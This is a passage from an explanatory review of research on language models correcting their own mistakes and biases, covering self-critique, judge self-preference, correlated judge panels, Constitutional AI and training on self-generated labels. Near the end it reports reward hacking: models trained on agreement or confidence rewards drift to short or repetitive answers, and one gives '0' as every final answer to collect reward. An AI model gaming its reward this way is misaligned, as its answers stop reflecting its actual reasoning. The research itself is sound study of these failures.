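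The planted errors exaggerate how much a model can gain from a change of perspective. Tsui also collected models' own mistakes and presented them as someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This low rate is much closer to what we would expect if the argument against unaided correction were right. When a model misses a mistake, it may lack the necessary knowledge, or the tendency that caused the mistake may also keep the model from noticing it. A bias from pretraining could easily be among the missed mistakes, because the model has the same learned association whoever wrote the text.

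### Learning to check through reinforcement learning

Developers can also train a model to check its work. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, starting with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model solved 52.6% of a set of competition maths problems on its first attempt, but only 41.4% after it was asked to correct any errors. When fine-tuned on examples of its successful corrections, it still did worse on its second attempt, falling from 55.4% to 41.2%. Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones produced a gain of only 1.8 points between attempts. Models trained in these ways tended to leave their first answer almost unchanged, or learned to fix the original model's mistakes but not the new ones they made after training.

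The method that worked, SCoRe, has the model practise on its own current mistakes:

1. The model answers a problem and then tries to improve the answer.
2. In the first stage of training, it earns rewards for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to its original behaviour. This prevents it from simply perfecting the first answer and repeating it.
3. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

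After this training, the model's second attempt was 4.4 points better than its first. The trained model receives no outside information when it revises an answer, so it is correcting itself in the strict sense. But it learned this skill from an outside signal, because a program compared every attempt with a reference answer during training. Nobody had to rate the model's answers.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned in a similar way, from rewards for answers that a program could check. Their reasoning often contains phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate". Tsui found that the blind spot in these models is small. It is sometimes negative, which means that the model corrects its own text slightly more often than a user's.

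These phrases don't always indicate useful checking. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning and examined more than a million samples of their reasoning on maths, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. The models changed strategy midway in about 6.3% of cases. These changes didn't become more common with training, and answers that included them were typically less accurate. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) also reports that longer self-correction in small models goes with lower accuracy. But harder problems may cause both the extra revision and the lower accuracy. The training in the first study was also brief and raised maths accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, so its results may not apply to large models with far more training.

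Reconsideration did help when a program prompted a model to try again whenever its word choices showed high uncertainty, which raised accuracy on one maths test by 8.41 points. The program had no access to the right answers, so the improvement needed no outside signal. But the method depends on the model being unsure, so a stereotype that the model states with confidence would rarely trigger it.

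It is unclear whether a model that learns to check its maths will also correct its stereotypes. Some transfer between subjects is possible, because Tsui's fine-tuning reduced the blind spot on maths problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about maths. The evidence on bias is less encouraging. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, still lost 6.7 points when Feng and colleagues asked it to revise. A developer could reward a model directly for unbiased answers on BBQ because the test has an answer key, but there is no such key for assessing a résumé.

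### A test on newer models

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models, five of them at or near the frontier in mid-2026, for a stereotype about age. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had written by hand about whether they were happy. The youngest wrote formally and cautiously, while the oldest wrote about hockey tickets. The models had to match each text to its writer's age and sex. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing, but reported an average confidence of 88%.

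Lee then added one sentence saying that writers may adapt their style to their audience. This raised one model's accuracy by 21 points and brought another's to 100%, but had no detectable effect on the three weakest models. As in the experiments by Ganguli and colleagues, a hint about the bias helped only the models that could use it.

The study used only three texts, which Lee chose because they defy the stereotype, so we can't tell from it how often such errors occur in ordinary use. But it does include a clear case of a model describing a bias it had failed to avoid. DeepSeek V4 had been the least accurate and most confident of the six models. When Lee revealed the ages and asked for an explanation, it mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 replies.

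## Studies of models as judges of their own and others' answers

To revise a wrong answer, a model has to notice the error and then repair it. Studies of judge models test only the first step. They are directly relevant to the argument's third premise, that a model's judgments share the errors of its answers. If they shared all of those errors, a model would always prefer its own wrong answer to another model's right one.

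### Scores that rise while quality does not

An early measurement comes from Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*. (This is a different group from the one that studied when developers can debias a judge.) Six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini, translated sentences into English, then criticised, scored and revised their translations for up to ten rounds. A translation started at 0 and lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, down to −25. Self-bias is the average of

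model's score for its own translation − true score.

A graduate student's scores for a sample of translations from Yoruba served as the true scores. Compared with these, GPT-4 overrated its own translations by 8.06 points at first and by 14.6 points after ten rounds of revision. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.62 to 17.6 points. The translations did not measurably improve over those rounds.

One of the sentences was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 wrote that four rats without diabetes had developed the disease. It then revised its sentence twice, changing little except the wording. The score it gave itself rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

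Some of this growth would occur even if the model had no preference for its own work. The procedure kept a revision only if the model's score for it went up, which tends to select translations that the model has overrated by chance. For example, Llama 2 7B's self-bias was 8.75 with a single attempt, but 20.9 when it chose the one it scored highest out of 32. The measure also compares a model's scores with the true quality of its work rather than with its scores for other models' work, so a model that overrates every model's work will show self-bias too.

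Xu and colleagues then replaced the model's own criticism with feedback from InstructScore, a scoring model that could see a reference translation. It reported the place, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. The scores now stayed closer to the truth, and the translations improved over five rounds. GPT-4's score on the sentence about mice rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions, so it could repair errors that it had failed to find. The feedback relied on a reference text, but nobody had to rate the revisions.

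### When a model's own answers really are better

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chae and colleagues also had ten models judge selections of story elements without knowing who had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 out of 7 and the others 3.79, but nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's selections among the best. The preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

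On questions with known answers, researchers can look only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right. A vote for its own answer is then certainly a mistake. But it may not be favouritism, because the judge has already failed the question and may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this as follows:

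1. They show the judge its own wrong answer beside a right one, and record the probability that it votes for its own.
2. They replace its answer with a wrong answer to the same question from a different model, and record the probability again.
3. They subtract the second probability from the first. Only the surplus counts as self-preference.

These are the results for three of the 11 models on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from earlier:

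| Judge | MATH500: vote for own wrong answer | MATH500: surplus | MMLU: vote for own wrong answer | MMLU: surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% | −3.8 points | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8% | −1.6 points | 33.9% | −5.9 points |

The correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference across all nine datasets and 98.76% on MATH500. The MATH500 figure is an average across models, and it hides the self-preference that remained in some of them because scores below zero count as reductions of more than 100%. Qwen2.5-72B kept a surplus of 20 points, although it had only 20 wrong answers to test. On MMLU, seven of the 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own answers.

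This is reassuring about favouritism, but much less so about the premise, which predicts that a model will be a weak judge of the questions it gets wrong itself. Llama-3.3-70B's MMLU figures imply that it gave other models' wrong answers about a 42% chance of being correct, so it judged those questions poorly whoever had answered them.

The overlap is far from complete, though. On MATH500, 10 of the 11 models assigned their own wrong answer a probability below 50%, several of them well below, so seeing the right answer often helped a model that had failed to produce it. On MMLU, only five did. A wrong step in a maths solution may be easier to notice than a false belief about history or law.

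### Stronger judges and more reasoning

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured self-preference in 20 models using 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored all the answers out of ten, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within a quarter of a point. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. A model counted as preferring its own answer only if it chose that answer both times. The researchers then took the rate at which the model preferred its own answers and subtracted the rate at which it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

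Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Capability did not predict the direction of the bias. Of the 13 models that reliably recognised a clearly better answer, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four favoured other models' answers by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral.

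The study relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to judge which answers are equally good. If those two judges rate some real merit too low, a model that rates it correctly will look biased. Three human experts checked answers that were especially hard to separate, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8% of pairs, so the standard is reasonable but not exact.

Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict sometimes slightly increased self-preference. But when four biased judges instead had to pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, self-preference fell by an average of 31.5%.

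Better criteria don't remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave judges rubrics, lists of yes-or-no requirements that a program could check. They measured how often a judge marked a requirement as met when the answer had failed it, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5's ratio on coding problems was 20.15, but it was 97% accurate overall, so the ratio describes how a small number of errors were distributed.

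The ratio doesn't seem to be high simply because GPT-5 writes better code, whose failures might be harder to spot. When the code was sorted into four groups by how difficult 12 judges found it, the ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and fell to zero only in the easiest. GPT-5 may instead overlook the same unusual case when it checks a program as when it writes one. The results for its smaller relative, gpt-oss-120b, fit this explanation well. That model's ratio was 5.97 for its own failed code and 8.95 for GPT-5's. Related models overlooking similar cases can explain the higher ratio for GPT-5's code, whereas a preference for its own code can't.

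More reasoning did not clearly reduce the ratio. On IFEval, a test of instructions such as "use no commas", GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 with low reasoning effort and 1.60 with high effort, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 1.56 to 1.63. These estimates are imprecise (GPT-5's at high effort could be anywhere from 0.57 to 2.82), so a modest improvement is harder to rule out than a dramatic one.

Self-preference was weak or absent when a model only had to decide whether to accept a correction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, collected 85 drafts that broke an IFEval instruction and paired each with an edit that the official checking program confirmed would fix it. The model that had written the draft rejected the edit 15.3% of the time. A model that had not written the draft rejected it 20.4% of the time, and the difference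 could be due to chance. In 38 of the 39 rejections by models that had written the draft, the stated reason was a flaw in the edit, such as breaking a limerick's rhyme scheme, and in the other it was a preference for the original.

This study used four mid-sized models, and some of the comparison models were much stricter than others. Guey and Bougault say they can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. Still, the result suggests that models don't much resist corrections to their own work. The coding results come from a different task, in which the judge has to find the failure unaided.

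### Why more judges add little

If a model overlooks its own errors, a developer might have several other models vote on its answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their decisions with the majority answer of 100 people.

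The majority of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual accuracies but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The reason is that their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

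For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.391) = 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure, but they were compared with their own majority view, which may inflate their score.

All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when less than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. In half of these cases, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction". This systematic bias is common to all seven model families, so voting can't average it out. Better weighting of the judges recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy across four datasets, even with access to the correct answers.

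Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model on one test. Combining judges from different model families helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. More capable judges were less affected by the order of the answers, but even MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed.

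Panels reduce self-preference because most of the judges didn't write the answer. In the coding experiment, a committee of five judges lowered the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. But Pombal and colleagues found that committee members still agreed more than chance would predict on requirements that every model had failed. Since the correct verdict was always "failed", their agreement could only come from passing the same bad answers.

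Researchers can also mistake agreement among models for confirmation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that judge models' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match that model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not.

### A judge that criticises its own verdicts

The strongest evidence for self-correction comes from Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. They had three models choose between answers in tests of seven biases: length, order, claims about what most people prefer (bandwagon), positive tone (sentiment), invented citations (authority), confident wording and elaborate formatting. Each test has 500 items.

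Yin and colleagues compared three procedures. In the standard procedure, the judge gave a verdict after a general instruction to avoid bias. In the warning procedure, the instruction also named and described the particular bias. In self-critique, the judge gave a verdict under the standard instruction, analysed whether the named bias had influenced it, and then decided again. Each cell gives the scores for the three procedures in that order. For order bias, the score is the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places; for the other biases, it is the percentage of correct choices.

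| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Order | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
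| Confidence | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 scores, by up to 15.2 points. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's score on order. The warning improved only 13 scores. Some of the gains from self-critique are tiny (Claude's gain on confidence amounts to two questions), but so many improvements are hard to attribute to chance.

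The models also did better than RBD-8B, a small, specialised outside critic that other researchers had trained to detect four of the seven biases. On the other three biases, RBD-8B's advice lowered five of nine scores. Its advice also made all three judges less consistent about order, although it had been trained to detect that bias.

The judges also did not favor their own verdicts. In a further test with Claude, Yin and colleagues told the critic that the verdict was either its own or another model's, and the scores differed by at most 0.8 points.

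Yin and colleagues tested for authority, confidence and formatting biases by using a model to add the misleading feature to the wrong answer and make the right one plainer or more hesitant. This made the task easier than ordinary judging, because the more impressive answer was always wrong and a judge could not lose points by distrusting citations too much. In ordinary use, citations often indicate a better answer, so a judge that discounts every citation would introduce a new bias.

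### The false citation that the critic noticed

Self-critique was least effective against authority bias. Claude chose the wrong answer in 106 of the 500 items under the standard procedure. Self-critique corrected 28 of these errors (26.4%), while the warning corrected 62 (58.5%).

Claude was given two answers to a question about what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The right answer, worded hesitantly, was that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The wrong answer was that Wakefield had documented a link between vaccination and autism. Claude chose the wrong answer. As critic, it then wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had not confirmed any link, but added that the wrong answer addressed the question more directly, so the verdict seemed to rest on relevance rather than respect for authority. It concluded that there was no bias, and the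 wrong verdict stood.

So the critic had the relevant knowledge, but its task was to decide whether a bias had *caused* the verdict, and to answer no unless the evidence was clear. A choice can nearly always be explained without bias, even when it is wrong. The warning avoided this problem because it was an instruction to ignore citations and consider only whether each answer was true. A critic that checked whether the chosen answer was true might also do better, but Yin and colleagues did not test one.

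The same caution also kept self-critique from changing any correct verdict to a wrong one on the authority test, whereas in the experiments by Huang, Chen and colleagues, a general request to find problems led models to abandon many right answers.

### Why self-critique works for these judges

Yin and colleagues reply to Huang, Chen and colleagues that a bias differs from a reasoning error because the model already has the knowledge to judge fairly but fails to use it. This fits the Wakefield case and most of their other items. Claude scored 99.0% on the confidence test before any correction, so it clearly had the knowledge to reject the claim that hair grows after death, however firmly an answer stated it. The reply doesn't cover cases where the model itself has a false belief, since the critic would have it too.

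Model strength explains part of the difference. These judges are much newer than the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 models whose accuracy fell after a review, and than most of the small models that did worse in Feng and colleagues' tests. But stronger judges did not gain more. Self-critique raised Gemma's scores by an average of 7.3 points and Claude's by 3.0, because Gemma had more errors to repair. A judge probably needs to be strong enough to recognise the bias when it looks for it, and beyond that point a stronger judge has less to gain.

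The task also matters. A judge choosing between two answers is given the right one, and the length, citation or formatting that misled it is visible in the text. Having the right answer available can't be the whole explanation, because the common-sense questions on which GPT-3.5 did badly also listed it among the options. But those questions had no single misleading feature for a critic to look for.

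Finally, the critic's instructions named the bias to look for. Yin and colleagues tested how much this mattered by asking Claude whether "any systematic bias" had affected its verdict, without naming one. Averaged over the seven tests, this general instruction gained about 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 for the instruction that named the bias, although they describe it as nearly as effective. Nearly all of its gain came from order, sentiment and authority, and there was no gain on bandwagon. Giving Claude definitions of all seven biases, without saying which one applied, gained about 2.1 points and matched the specific instruction on citations.

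A developer could therefore write such a checklist once and use it on any number of verdicts without human ratings, but only for biases that are already known. Even the version that doesn't name the biases doesn't test whether a model can discover them, because researchers have written about several of them since at least 2023, and Claude may have learned about them in pretraining. None of these experiments shows a model finding and correcting a bias that nobody had described.

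## Experiments that train a model on its own labels

A judge model that criticises its own verdicts has to do so for each new verdict, because the critique doesn't change its weights. Developers can make the corrections last by training the model on its corrected answers or labels, but this also makes any wrong corrections last.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. They started from a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would readily explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi. Training then went like this:

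1. The model answers a request that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.
2. It criticises its answer in light of a written principle and rewrites it. It does this several times, with a principle drawn at random each time.
3. Developers fine-tune the original model on the final rewrites.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that better follows a principle.
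5. Developers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, for a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for harm. This was partly because the raters who produced those labels had rewarded evasive answers, so the earlier assistants often refused to discuss anything controversial. For the new comparisons, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This gave the AI labels an advantage, because the earlier raters had not received that instruction.

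The method still required a lot of human input. People wrote a few worked examples and roughly ten principles, which Bai and colleagues acknowledge choosing in a fairly ad hoc way. People also rated answers for helpfulness, and these ratings were used to train both the starting model and the final reward model, which also learned from AI labels for harm. The method replaced only the human ratings for harm, which would normally number in the tens of thousands.

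So a model can apply a standard that people wrote without people rating its answers. But the critique covers one answer at a time, so it would miss the age gap in the résumés from the hiring example.

### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and removed the written principles as well. Their method, internal coherence maximization, takes a base model and a pile of unlabelled claims, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. The score for a set of labels is

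α · Σ log *p*(label of claim *i* | claim *i*, all other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. Contradictions come from a simple rule, such as that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be correct.

For example, a model might label two pairs of opposite claims about which behavior is more harmless. One pair compares lying with honesty, and the other compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code. The rule against contradictions requires the model to mark one claim in each pair true and the other false. The model's concept of harmlessness links honesty with correct code, so it gets the best score by marking the claims that favor honesty and correct code as true.

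With thousands of claims, no computer can try every combination, so the search builds up the labels gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model finds likeliest in view of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, relabel the claims involved in whichever consistent way scores highest.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, but less and less often, so that early mistakes don't trap the search.
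5. Repeat, returning to earlier claims as well as new ones.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels and compared them with models trained on labels from other sources. These are the accuracies on new examples:

| Task | Model's own labels | Benchmark labels | GPT-4o's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
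| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

For Alpaca, the benchmark labels are single judgments by ordinary human annotators, and the model's own labels worked slightly better.

The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant to pretraining because the test's questions invite common misconceptions. A base model that has read those misconceptions many times could still label them almost as well as the answer key. We would expect this if pretraining text also contains the corrections and the search can find them. Another possible explanation is that Llama's pretraining text included TruthfulQA's answers, which are public. Wen and colleagues can't check this, but they point out that the method also worked on private data from Anthropic.

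On the blog posts, five human annotators reached only 60%, so the model's labels were much better than theirs. But this task rewards using statistical associations between a writer's sex and style, which would be a fault in a hiring tool. The result shows that a model can detect a pattern in text better than people can, but not that it can determine when to ignore the pattern.

The method failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They imagined someone who prefers poems that mention the sun, and generated pairs in which only one poem did. Llama 70B, which was given no hint about this preference, did no better than chance at labelling the better poem. More searching could not have helped, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favours the sun. A company's own idea of a good résumé could be just as hard for the method to find.

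In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues labelled 5,000 pairs of answers with the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another Anthropic reward model assigned these scores, so they measure agreement with the company's existing standard, not directly with users. Wen and colleagues suggest combining their method with Constitutional AI, using the search to label which answer follows a written principle. People would still have to check that the model interprets the principle as they meant it.

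### When truth is not the most prominent pattern

Labels can be easy to predict from one another for reasons unrelated to truth. This would happen, for example, if someone marked every left-wing claim true and every right-wing claim false.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built tests in which this could happen. They had a model label examples, put those labels into its next prompt, and repeated the process. They did this instead of running the full search or fine-tuning any models because it takes less compute. Earlier work had found that it gives labels of similar accuracy. They also tested probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They trained some probes on unlabelled pairs of contradictory statements, and another on labelled statements about which of two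 numbers is larger, hoping that it could then distinguish true statements from false ones in general.

In one test, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues then added a character to the prompt who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense lowered it by less than 2. The loss seems to depend on how prominent the irrelevant feature is to the model.

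Another test used LIAR, a collection of public statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for accuracy and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's output mostly matched political leaning when the prompt asked for it, but nearly every method's output still matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked for accuracy. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many probes of one type. Similarly, on comments from a news site, most methods tracked toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

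This result illustrates the pretraining argument. Pretraining determines which patterns are most prominent to a model. If the model then judges labels by its own sense of what fits together, it returns the most prominent pattern, which may be a bias. The labels look coherent whether or not they are biased, so checking their coherence doesn't reveal the bias. Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure, because developers most want such methods where they have no correct labels to check against.

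The results also suggest that not every outside signal is enough. The probe trained on number comparisons had correct outside labels but still picked out political leaning. To separate truth from political leaning, a signal probably has to include cases where political leaning doesn't predict truth. People could supply those cases, but so could a database of checked facts.

The tests on LIAR and the maths problems used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. A larger model might follow the instruction to judge accuracy, since Wen and colleagues had found that their method improved with model size. But even with the 70B model, when 99% or more of the training examples were harmless computer commands, no method that learned from them could reliably rank malicious commands as more suspicious. In another test, the methods were about as confident in labelling political opinions true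 or false as in labelling maths solutions. A model labelling its own data on fairness could therefore treat a disputed value as a settled fact.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training needs less from the model, because a developer chooses in advance what it should ignore. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-3.5 questions in the ordinary way and saved its reasoning and answers. They then added a misleading cue to each question, such as a user's guess, and trained the model to give its saved response anyway. The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning,

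−Σ log *p*(*y* | *x* with cue),

where *y* is the response that the original model gave to the question *x* without the cue. The loss is low when the model finds its own uninfluenced response likely even with the cue present. In the training data, the cue pointed to a random option, so it was sometimes right. This taught the model to disregard the cue instead of always doing the opposite.

The training used only one kind of cue, in which a user suggests an answer. Chua and colleagues then tested nine kinds of cue on new tasks. For most of them, the table shows how many percentage points more often the model picked a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. As a control, they trained another copy of GPT-3.5 on its own responses with no cues added.

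| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User suggests an answer | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer planted in the model's reply | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Same question shown earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square that marked right answers in earlier examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
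| Bets judged by how they turned out | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two answers | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The bias from users' suggestions fell by 86%, and the average of the other eight fell by 37%. This is encouraging because the training never targeted those eight, and developers can't list every cue in advance. Varying the wording of the suggestion helped a great deal, since the other biases fell by only 20% when the training used a single version. The training clearly failed on answer order. Chua and colleagues suspect this is because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to learn to ignore.

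For this type of bias, comparing two prompts may work better than asking people to rate answers, because a rater who saw only the response would struggle to find anything wrong with logical-looking reasons for the answer that the cue suggested. Responses with such reasons made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5's responses on MMLU before training and 15.1% after.

Like any method that compares two prompts, this one can't correct an error that the model makes both with and without the cue, because it trains the model to give the saved response even if that response is false. The biases it does remove may not come from pretraining, since Gupta and colleagues found that similar cues barely affected most base models.

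A later paper, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), compared this method with one that trains a model's internal activity, instead of its answers, to be the same with and without the cue. Training on answers protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but training on internal activity had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. The paper adds that both methods have a practical advantage over human-written examples because the current model can always generate fresh targets.

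### Rewarding agreement and confidence

All of these methods select or alter what the model learns from. Without that, training a model on its own text doesn't seem to help. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) had two OLMo-2 models each write a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and continued their pretraining on the result, for three rounds. The smaller model's average on six tests fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, depending on how its text began. The larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Training the smaller model on a billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data instead raised its average to 60.6. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that reported cases of self-improvement probably succeeded because of the procedures people designed around the model.

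One popular procedure has a model answer each question many times and rewards the attempts that match its most common answer. He et al. used this to train Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems. On three competition tests, it at first worked as well as training with the correct answers, and sometimes better. Then the model's accuracy fell while its answers to each question kept becoming more consistent. The researchers varied four main settings across five kinds of reward based on agreement or confidence, and nearly every combination eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps.

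Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word multiplies that probability by another number below one. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting, but a model can also exploit that reward by giving the same answer every time. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that, after 846 training steps on science questions, answered "0" to one question about a sugar solution and another about a spinning wheel. Its reasoning contained the right answers, including 68.4 grams of sugar, but every attempt gave 0 as its final answer and so received full reward.

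He and colleagues also trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. That fits the theory of sharpening. But when they trained it on six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. Theories that treat each question separately, like the earlier calculation with 25 votes, can't explain this.

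Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. A training step adds up the weight changes from hundreds of questions and applies the total. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to it, so a single wrong label does little harm to its own question. The harm depends on whether many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

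The sum of 256 arrows of length 1 has a length of about 16 if their directions are unrelated, and 256 if they all point the same way. Correct labels on maths problems partly share a direction because they all reinforce sound reasoning. The errors in the majority answers turned out to be nearly unrelated, so they mostly cancel in a large batch.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues took correct labels and made some of them wrong on purpose. They then measured the cosine between the resulting change to the weights and the change that correct labels would produce. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and a negative value means that training moves away from the right answers. (Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.)

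| Labels | Share wrong | Cosine with correct training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Errors that follow a rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Errors that follow a rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. Random errors did no measurable harm to the direction of training, while the same number of systematic errors nearly ruined it.

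A model can correct some of its own mistakes by training on its own labels. Qwen3-4B's majority answer was at first wrong on 66 of 134 hard maths problems outside the training set. After 20 steps of training on the model's own majority answers, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance would produce. Correct labels helped more, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on a larger set of 500 problems from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for the model's own labels.

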